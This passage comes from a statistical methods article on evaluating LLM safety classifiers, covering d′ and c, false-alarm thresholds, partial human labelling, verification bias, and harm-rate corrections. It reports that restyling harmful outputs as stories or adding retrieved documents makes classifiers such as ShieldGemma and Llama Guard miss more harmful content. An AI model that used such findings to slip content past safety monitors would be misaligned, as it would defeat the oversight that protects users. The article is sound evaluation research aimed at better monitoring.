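In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these formulas to 13 chat models, counting a refusal of an unsafe request as a detection. Clearer safety instructions made the models refuse more, and average *c* fell from 0.51 to 0.36. The models did not become reliably better at telling which requests were unsafe. Average *d′* was 2.36 with the vaguest instructions and 2.41 with the most specific, a difference that was not significant. Because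 *z* is infinite at rates of 0 and 1, Gupta and Tanwisuth added half an item to each cell of the confusion matrix before computing the rates.

The storytelling test by Eiras and colleagues makes a good example, since it also covered 50 safe outputs. For the HarmBench classifier, detection fell from 0.88 to 0.64 and the FPR from 0.22 to 0.14:

- Originals: *z*(0.88) = 1.175 and *z*(0.22) = −0.772, so *d′* = 1.95 and *c* = −0.20.
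- Stories: *z*(0.64) = 0.358 and *z*(0.14) = −1.080, so *d′* = 1.44 and *c* = +0.36.

The same calculation for all four classifiers gives:

| Originals → stories (recomputed) | Flagged, of 100 outputs | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 55 → 39 | 1.95 → 1.44 | −0.20 → +0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 30 → 17 | 1.28 → 1.23 | +0.64 → +1.14 |
| WildGuard | 55 → 47 | 3.23 → 2.73 | −0.44 → +0.19 |
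| Llama Guard 3 | 54 → 58 | 2.93 → 2.97 | −0.29 → −0.57 |

ShieldGemma's FNR rose by 20 points with almost no change in *d′*. If the model behind *d′* is right, lowering ShieldGemma's threshold until the FPR on stories returned to 10% would raise detection to 48%, close to the original 50%. For the HarmBench classifier, lowering the threshold until the FPR on stories returned to 22% would raise detection to 75%, recovering 11 of the 24 points lost.

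This repair needs a separate threshold for stories, and so a way to recognise them. Lowering the threshold for all text would cause more false alarms on everything else. There may be no good compromise threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the best threshold for one prompt classifier varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets.

### How certain the two changes are

The standard error of *d′* comes from the usual approximation for a transformed proportion. With *n*₁ harmful items, *n*₀ safe items and φ for the height of the normal curve,

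**SE²(d′) = H(1 − H)/(n₁ × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(n₀ × φ(z(F))²)**

and the standard error of *c* is half that of *d′*. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* works an example with 14 items of each kind, where a *d′* of 1.13 has a standard error of 0.50. For the HarmBench classifier the standard errors are 0.30 on the originals and 0.29 on the stories.

This time, the standard error of the change depends on how many false alarms, as well as misses, occurred in both styles, and those counts are unpublished. The number of false alarms common to both styles could be anywhere from zero to seven.

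| HarmBench classifier (recomputed) | Fall in *d′*: 0.51 | Rise in *c*: 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors overlap as much as possible | SE 0.26, interval 0.00 to 1.01 | SE 0.13, interval 0.31 to 0.81 |
| Verdicts unrelated | SE 0.42, interval −0.31 to 1.32 | SE 0.21, interval 0.15 to 0.97 |
| Errors overlap as little as possible | SE 0.46, interval −0.40 to 1.42 | SE 0.23, interval 0.11 to 1.02 |

The shift towards "safe" is significant under every pairing. The loss of discrimination is significant only under the most favourable pairing, and the margin there is less than a hundredth of a unit, which is too small for the approximation to resolve. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in *d′* of this size, a study would need about 100 items of each kind with the most favourable pairing, or about 260 if the verdicts were unrelated.

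The equal-spread assumption adds further uncertainty that no standard error includes. If the scores of safe outputs were about 2.7 times as spread out as those of harmful outputs, a shift in the threshold alone would produce all four of the HarmBench classifier's rates. If the harmful scores were more spread out instead, the real loss of discrimination would be larger than 0.51, because *d′* then overstates performance more at stricter criteria. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* found this second pattern in people's visual detection, where *d′* was on average 36% higher than a measure that allows for unequal spreads. One pair of rates before the perturbation and one after are not enough to determine which case applies to a classifier, but its scores could be.

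### Four ways to report the changes

The HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma had similar changes in FNR and FPR, but they look quite different on other measures. The middle two rows below rely on the equal-spread normal model.

| Originals → stories (recomputed) | HarmBench classifier | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Change in FNR, change in FPR | +24 points, −8 points | +20 points, −6 points |
| FNR at the original FPR | 12% → 25% | 50% → 52% |
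| AUROC | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.82 → 0.81 |
| FNR + FPR | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.74 |

**Reporting the differences in both recall and FPR, each with an interval,** shows how a classifier's performance changes if its threshold stays the same, and it needs no model. *ToolRosetta* (2026) does this for classifiers that judge AI agents' tool calls. When the calls were in prose, Llama 4 Maverick's recall rose by 6.9 points (interval 4.0 to 9.8) and its FPR by 1.7 points (0.1 to 3.5). The paper also counts 3 newly missed unsafe steps and 35 newly blocked safe ones, so readers can see the changes that cancelled out. The two differences don't show whether a new threshold would help. For example, readers couldn't tell from the first row of the table that ShieldGemma's loss might be almost entirely repairable.

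**FNR at a fixed FPR.** The researcher resets the threshold in each condition to keep the FPR the same. The resulting FNR shows how much detection is still achievable, but not how much worse a deployed classifier performs when its threshold is left unchanged. This method also requires the classifier's scores.

AUROC uses all the scores and needs no threshold, but it gives weight to false-alarm rates that no operator would accept. Tehabsim and colleagues report that MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of harmful prompts but detected only 11% of them at an FPR of 5.4%. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts were normally distributed with equal variance, that AUROC would correspond to 73% detection at the same FPR.

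A cost-weighted sum combines both kinds of error. If a share π of items is harmful, the expected cost per item is π × FNR × (cost of a miss) + (1 − π) × FPR × (cost of a false alarm). This is the natural measure for deciding whether to keep a classifier, but the result depends heavily on the weights. If 1 item in 100 is harmful, the HarmBench classifier has a lower expected cost on stories than on originals unless a miss is more than 33 times as costly as a false alarm. Accuracy on a balanced test set is the special case with equal weights, and it too can fall when only the threshold is wrong. ShieldGemma's accuracy, for example, dropped from 70% to 63%.

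The first option seems the best default for a perturbation study, because readers can compute a cost from the two differences, and *d′* and *c* from the rates. Researchers who have scores should also report the FNR at a fixed FPR if they have enough safe items.

### How many safe items a 1% false-alarm rate needs

A threshold for a low FPR depends on the few safe items with the highest scores. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), for example, aimed for an FPR below 2% by placing the threshold just above the fourth-highest of 192 safe scores. This gives three false alarms in 192, or 1.6%, but the true FPR at such a threshold could easily be from 0.6% to 4.5%.

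If the threshold lies just above the *k*-th highest of *n* independent safe scores, the true FPR follows a Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution, with a mean of *k*/(*n* + 1). The last column below shows how this variation affects the FNR of a hypothetical classifier with normally distributed scores and a *d′* of 2.5, whose FNR is 43% at exactly 1% FPR.

| Safe items | Threshold just above | True FPR, middle 95% | Resulting FNR |
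|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | highest | 0.05% to 7.1% | 15% to 78% |
| 100 | highest | 0.03% to 3.6% | 24% to 84% |
| 200 | 2nd highest | 0.1% to 2.8% | 28% to 70% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.5% to 1.7% | 35% to 54% |
| 5,000 | 50th highest | 0.7% to 1.3% | 39% to 47% |

A threshold set on 50 safe items has an average true FPR of 2%, so 50 items are too few for a 1% target. With 100, a single unusual safe item can move the FNR by tens of percentage points, and labelling more harmful items does not reduce this error. Shire and Kim used 1,000 safe prompts to set each threshold in the first part of their study and 5,000 in the second.

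Detection can change more sharply with the threshold on real scores than on normally distributed ones. On the family of prompts that MTK mostly missed, Tehabsim and colleagues found that detection rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, or from 27 to 38 false alarms on their 500 safe test prompts. An FNR at a single fixed FPR would be close to arbitrary here, but a plot of the FNR over a range of FPRs would show how sharply it changes.

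## Studies that labelled only some of the outputs

Benchmark prompts usually come with labels, so a study can use thousands of them, but people have to read and label a chat model's responses one by one. Two studies reduced this work by using classifier verdicts to choose which responses people read. She et al. labelled responses on which a verdict had flipped. Schwinn et al., in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labelled responses that one classifier had flagged. Neither method gives an FNR for the classifier used to select responses, because people never read some or all of the harmful responses it missed. Also labelling a random sample of unflagged responses makes it possible to estimate the FNR, but the estimate is imprecise when harmful responses are rare.

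### From flip rates to miss rates

For queries, She and colleagues needed no new labels, because all 6,795 came from collections of harmful requests. Let *f* be the share of verdicts that flipped when they added retrieved documents, and *s* the share of those flips that went from right to wrong. On harmful items, every flip for the worse is a new miss and every other flip is a recovery. So *b*/*n* = *f* × *s* and *c*/*n* = *f* × (1 − *s*), and subtracting one from the other gives

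**change in FNR = f × (2s − 1)**

Sampling error is small with this many queries. For Llama Guard 4's rise of about 19 points, the paired Wald interval runs from 18 to 20. The mix of queries probably matters more, since nearly half came from a single collection.

The formula also changes how to interpret one of the study's findings. She and colleagues varied the number of retrieved documents from one to ten and concluded that the first document already makes the classifiers unstable, while further ones add few flips. But *s* rose steeply for two of the classifiers as documents were added. For Llama Guard 4 it rose from 55.1% to 94.7%, which raises the factor 2*s* − 1 from 0.10 to 0.89. For Llama Guard 3 it rose from 50.4% to 75.1%, which raises the factor from 0.01 to 0.50. At the same flip rate, ten documents would therefore raise Llama Guard 4's FNR nearly nine times as much as one document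 would. With one document, new misses and recoveries almost cancelled out for both classifiers, which the flip rate doesn't show because it counts both as flips.

### What 150 labelled flips can show

In the second half of the study, eight chat models generated 54,179 responses, and the same five classifiers judged each response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its retrieved documents. Verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases on average. Nobody had labelled the responses, so She and colleagues drew 30 flips per classifier at random and read them.

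| | Flips for the worse (recomputed) | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 17 of 30 | 39% to 73% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 of 30 | 19% to 51% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 of 30 | 56% to 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23 of 30 | 59% to 88% |
| All five | 96 of 150 | 56% to 71% |

Overall, more verdicts flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, the intervals include 50%, so the retrieved documents may have corrected as many verdicts as they made wrong.

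She and her colleagues read the 64% as evidence that classifiers often miss harmful content they had previously flagged. The labels don't show this, because a harmful request can draw a harmless response, such as a refusal, and a flip for the worse on a harmless response is a new false alarm. The published totals give only loose limits on the number of new misses. Adding ten flips per classifier on responses to harmless queries brought the labelled set to 200 flips, of which 127 were for the worse and 93 went from "safe" to "harmful". At most 93 of the 127 can therefore be false alarms, which leaves at least 34 new misses. At most 107 flips went from "harmful" to "safe", so there were at most 107 new misses. New misses therefore made up between 17% and 54% of the labelled flips.

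Even an exact count of new misses would not give the induced miss rate, because its denominator includes harmful responses that the classifier detected both times, and those are not flips. Suppose a classifier has 400 new misses among 10,000 responses. The induced miss rate is 25% if it detected another 1,200 harmful responses both times, but 5% if it detected another 7,600. Calculating the FNR also requires a count of the harmful responses missed both times, which are mixed in with harmless responses that also received two "safe" verdicts. Labelled flips can be used to estimate *b* − *c*, the numerator of the change in FNR, if each label is published with the direction of its flip.

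### Labels only on flagged outputs

Schwinn and colleagues collected responses from four open chat models to 100 harmful requests, some sent plainly and some through methods designed to get around refusals. A classifier called StrongREJECT gave each response a score from 0 to 1, and people labelled only the responses that scored above 0.5, which produced 6,642 human labels. This limited the cost of labelling, since most responses were refusals or irrelevant text and one method produced up to 10,000 responses per request.

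These labels give StrongREJECT's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, but an early version of the paper gives inconsistent figures for it. It lists 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The counts are almost certainly right and the percentages swapped. People rated each response from 1 to 5, with 3 and above counting as harmful, and the paper reports that each rating was less common than the one below it. Ratings of 1 and 2 must therefore make up at least 40% of the responses, so 78% can't be harmful.

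Precision was therefore 22%. The confidence interval is 21% to 23% if the responses are independent, but each request has about 66 responses, which may be correlated. A correlation of 0.1 among them would widen the interval to about 19% to 24%. The 22% also applies only to this mix of models and methods, in which every combination had at least 105 labelled responses regardless of how often its responses were flagged.

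We can't estimate StrongREJECT's own FNR from these labels, because every harmful response that was labelled is one that StrongREJECT had flagged. A confusion matrix built from them would show an FNR of zero, whatever the true rate is. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. For example, if doctors take a biopsy only after a positive scan, the biopsies will never reveal a tumour that the scan missed.

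The labels do allow a comparison of other classifiers on the same responses, and Schwinn and colleagues tested four. Their accuracy was between 51% and 59%, which the paper describes as close to chance. The selection probably accounts for part of this, since every harmless response in the set is one that had already fooled StrongREJECT. An invented example shows the size such an effect can have. A first classifier reads 10,000 outputs, 500 of them harmful, and flags 450 of the harmful ones and 950 of the safe ones. A second classifier tends to make the same mistakes:

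| Second classifier | On all 10,000 outputs | On the 1,400 that the first flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FNR | 80/500 = 16% | 50/450 = 11% |
| FPR | 950/9,500 = 10% | 475/950 = 50% |
| Accuracy if harmful and safe counted equally | 87% | 69% |

Selection makes the FPR look much worse than it is and the FNR somewhat better. Both distortions depend on the classifiers sharing their errors, and Schwinn and colleagues report that they do. When three of the four classifiers were wrong about a response, the fourth was right only 17% to 30% of the time. So the near-chance accuracy fairly describes how the four classifiers perform on responses that StrongREJECT flags, but it is too pessimistic as an estimate for all the responses in a safety test.

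The paper also multiplies each method's reported success rate by precision, the adjustment that Gao suggests, which lowered several of the rates sharply. The result leaves out missed harm, so it is a lower limit. The full share is

**harm rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × (share of unflagged outputs that are harmful)**

and only labels on unflagged outputs can supply the last factor.

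### Estimating the FNR from both groups

Suppose a classifier flags 200 of 1,000 outputs and leaves the other 800 unflagged. A researcher draws 100 at random from each group and has people label them. The labellers find 80 harmful outputs in the flagged sample and 2 in the unflagged one.

| | Outputs | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 80 | 160 |
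| Unflagged | 800 | 100 | 2 | 16 |

Each labelled output represents two outputs in the flagged group and eight in the unflagged group. The 80 outputs labelled harmful in the flagged group therefore represent 160, and the 2 in the unflagged group represent 16, so the estimated FNR is 16/(160 + 16), or 9.1%. Pooling the labels without scaling them up would give 2/82, or 2.4%.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of misses, which is based on only two in the sample. The Wilson interval for 2 in 100 is 0.55% to 7.0%, or between 4 and 56 harmful outputs among the 800 unflagged ones. If the number of harmful outputs in the flagged group is held at 160, the FNR ranges from 2.7% to 26%. The interval for 80 in 100 is 71% to 87%, and varying the harmful share of the flagged group over that range, with the estimate of misses fixed, moves the FNR only between 8.5% and 10.1%.

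Half the labels therefore went to the wrong place. Write *h* for the share of a group that is harmful and *n* for the number of labels in it, with the subscripts u for unflagged and f for flagged. The odds of a miss, FNR/(1 − FNR), are the ratio of the two estimated totals, and the squared standard error of their logarithm is approximately

(1 − *h*ᵤ)/(*h*ᵤ*n*ᵤ) + (1 − *h*_f)/(*h*_f*n*_f)

For a fixed number of labels this is smallest when

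**nᵤ/n_f = √[((1 − hᵤ)/hᵤ) ÷ ((1 − h_f)/h_f)]**

The ratio of labels on unflagged outputs to labels on flagged ones does not depend on the sizes of the groups. Here it is √(49/0.25), or 14, so about 187 of 200 labels should go to unflagged outputs. The next table treats the 1,000 outputs as part of a longer stream and assumes that the shares of 80% and 2% hold. Its first row differs a little from the interval above because the table uses the normal approximation on the log-odds scale.

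| Labels on flagged outputs | Labels on unflagged outputs | 95% interval for an FNR of 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2.5% to 28% |
| 40 | 160 | 3.2% to 23% |
| 13 | 187 | 3.4% to 22% |
| 20 | 400 | 4.6% to 17% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 6.0% to 14% |

The second row shows what a random sample of 200 would produce on average, so an equal split is worse than not sorting the outputs. The best split is only slightly better than random, and a precise estimate requires many more labels on unflagged outputs. Since the researcher does not know the two shares beforehand, a few dozen labels in each group is a sensible start.

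Scores, or the verdicts of a second classifier, can make the estimate more precise with the same number of labels. Suppose 12 of the 16 missed outputs are among the 100 unflagged ones with the highest scores, and the other 4 are among the remaining 700. If the researcher samples the two groups separately, in the best proportion, the variance of the estimated number of misses is about 42% lower than with a simple random sample of the same size. The low-scoring group still needs labels, because leaving it out would bring back the verification bias.

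### Repeating the calculation after a perturbation

A perturbation that leaves the correct label unchanged also leaves the human labels valid, so the researcher can run the classifier on the altered versions of the 200 labelled outputs and keep the labels. The weights stay at two and eight, because they reflect how the researcher drew the sample and not what the classifier says afterwards. Suppose it now misses 16 of the 80 harmful outputs it had flagged and detects one of the two it had missed:

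| | Labelled outputs | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected both times (*a*) | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| Newly missed (*b*) | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| Recovered (*c*) | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Missed both times (*d*) | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The FNR rises by 13.6 points, from 9.1% to 22.7% (40/176). One more or one fewer recovery would shift that increase by 4.5 points, so it is hardly more reliable than the baseline FNR.

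The estimate of the induced miss rate is much more reliable. It is 16/80, or 20%, with a Wilson interval of 13% to 30%, and it uses no labels from the unflagged group. A study that labels only flagged outputs, as Schwinn and colleagues did, can therefore measure how a perturbation affects the classifier that did the flagging, provided it reports the induced miss rate and not the FNR. The recovery rate, 1/2, is based on too few outputs to be of much use.

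If the budget allows new labels, the researchers can first run the classifier on both versions of every output and then sample from all four combinations of verdicts. They already have labels for the two combinations in which the verdict flipped. Labelling some outputs flagged both times would let them estimate the induced miss rate, and labelling some called safe both times as well would let them estimate the FNR.

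### Correcting a harm rate with known error rates

The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening, removes the distortion that a classifier's errors cause in a measured harm rate. If a share π of outputs is harmful, the classifier flags

flagged share = π × (1 − FNR) + (1 − π) × FPR

and solving for π gives

**π = (flagged share − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)**

The two error rates come from a calibration set with human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the test outputs and the calibration set, and a rule for dividing the calibration labels between the two classes after a pilot of about ten labels per class. They argue for the method because it allows the calibration and test sets to contain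 different shares of harmful outputs. A researcher can calibrate on a set that is half harmful and apply the result to one that is 2% harmful, as long as the FNR and FPR are the same in both.

A perturbation breaks this condition by changing the classifier's error rates. In the restyling test by Eiras and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful original outputs and wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones. On outputs restyled as stories, it missed 36% and wrongly flagged 14%. Suppose 40% of a chat model's stories are harmful. The classifier then flags 34% of the stories (0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.14). With the error rates for stories, the formula returns the correct 40%. If the error rates for the original outputs are used instead, it returns (0.34 − 0.22)/0.66, or 18%, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected 34%.

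Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this failure for judges that mark answers right or wrong. The denominator, 1 − FNR − FPR, is Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags at random, and the error from any calibration mismatch grows in proportion to 1/*J*. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for answers by one chat model and 0.38 for answers by another. In one biology comparison, sharing a calibration set between the two chat models gave a confidently negative estimate of the difference in their accuracy, when the true difference was positive. Fiedler advises estimating *J* separately for each condition and reporting the difference in *J*, and warns that an interval for this difference that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing.

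There is little reason to expect safety classifiers to have stable error rates. Schwinn and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to plainly worded requests ranged from 45% for one chat model to 58% for another.

The correction also fails when calibration labels are few, and when harm is rare, most of the error comes from the FPR estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of review comments make similar points. In its calibration set, the classifier detected 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others. If it flagged 10% of pairs, the corrected rate would be 8.1%. But the Wilson interval for 3 in 94 is 1.1% to 9.0%, and the corrected rate would be 10.3% with the lower FPR and 1.3% with the higher one. The study accounts for this uncertainty by drawing new values for both error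 rates in each round of its bootstrap, which also resamples whole papers.

Smaller calibration sets can produce impossible estimates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the false positive rate for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. When a check flags nothing, the correction formula gives zero or less whatever the error rates are.

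### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the same ingredients without estimating an FNR or an FPR. It starts from the flagged share of all outputs and adds the average difference between human label and verdict in a labelled sample, counting harmful as 1 and safe as 0:

**harm rate = flagged share of all outputs + average of (human label − verdict)**

Suppose a classifier flags 20% of 10,000 outputs, and people label a random 200. The sample happens to contain 46 flagged outputs, 37 of them harmful, and 154 unflagged ones, 3 of them harmful. The human labels alone give an estimated harmful rate of 40/200, or 20%. PPI corrects the classifier's 20% for the 3 harmful outputs it missed and the 9 harmless ones it flagged, which gives 20% + (3 − 9)/200, or 17%. The PPI estimate is lower because it adjusts for the share of flagged outputs, which is 23% in the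 sample but 20% overall. The standard error falls from 2.8 percentage points to 1.8, about the same as using human labels alone on 500 outputs.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs human labels on a random sample of the outputs being studied, or labels weighted to correct for uneven sampling. Labelling only the flagged outputs is not enough. However, PPI assumes nothing about the classifier's error rates. After a perturbation, the researcher runs the classifier on all the altered outputs, labelled and unlabelled, and keeps the original human labels if they are still correct.

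*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. It also describes an "impute-then-average" estimate, which replaces each verdict with the share of outputs given that verdict that people found harmful. For a classifier with two verdicts, this is the same as the two-group calculation, which gives 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 17.6%, in the earlier example. In large samples, the estimate is as precise as PPI++, a version of PPI that multiplies the verdicts by a weight λ chosen to minimise the variance.

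These gains in estimating the harm rate hardly carry over to the FNR of the classifier that supplied the verdicts, because its misses are all in the unflagged group, where they have the same verdict as the safe outputs. In the worked example, knowing the exact size of both groups reduces the standard error of the FNR's log-odds by only about 5% compared with a plain random sample of 200. Verdicts from a different, more accurate classifier can help more.

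With very few labels, PPI++ can do worse than ignoring the classifier. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, estimated how often chat models refuse requests, using small labelled samples and 1,000 unlabelled responses. Compared with human labels alone, PPI++ cut the error by about 30% for some chat models and raised it by up to 20% for others. The weight λ is the covariance between labels and verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts. When nearly all verdicts are the same, as with a classifier that seldom flags anything, that variance is small, and a chance error in the covariance produces a badly wrong weight. Adding a constant to the denominator, as in ridge regression, keeps the weight small. In the case where PPI++ failed, this version had about 10% less error than human labels alone.

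Even with larger samples, prediction-powered inference can need more labels than an analysis that uses the labels alone, if the predictions are weak or there are few unlabelled items. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, repeats an analysis of deforestation with a deliberately crude model. The method then needed 40 labels to reach a significant result, compared with 35 using the labels alone. In a study of proteins with only 1,000 unlabelled items, it needed 869 labels, compared with 652 using the labels alone.

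Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that automatic labels are worth using if their squared correlation with the human labels is at least 0.4, and that the classifier is too poor if it is below 0.2. In the worked example, the squared correlation is 0.67. If 1% of outputs were harmful instead of 17.6%, the same classifier, with the same FNR and FPR, would have a squared correlation of 0.14, because its false alarms would far outnumber the harmful outputs. A classifier can therefore pass this test on a benchmark where half the outputs are harmful and fail it on live traffic where few are.

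### Errors in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. In the calculation with two groups, the effect of labelling errors depends on their type. If labellers miss a tenth of the harmful outputs in both groups, both estimated totals shrink by a tenth and the FNR stays at 9.1%. If they label 1% of safe outputs as harmful, about one of the two apparent misses in the unflagged sample is an error, and the true FNR is closer to 4.8%.

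Disagreement over labels that barely affects the estimate for flagged outputs can therefore ruin the estimate for unflagged ones. Schwinn and colleagues checked 90 labels from outside annotators and agreed with about 95% of them, which is high enough agreement for estimating a precision of 22%. If a fifth of such disagreements were safe outputs labelled harmful, the same annotators would produce the 1% error above. Having a second and third person read every unflagged output labelled "harmful" would fix this and takes little work, because there are so few of them.

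The annotators should not know what the classifier decided. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the automatic verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases the labels towards that verdict. For an unflagged output, the bias is towards "safe", which would hide the misses that the sample was meant to find.
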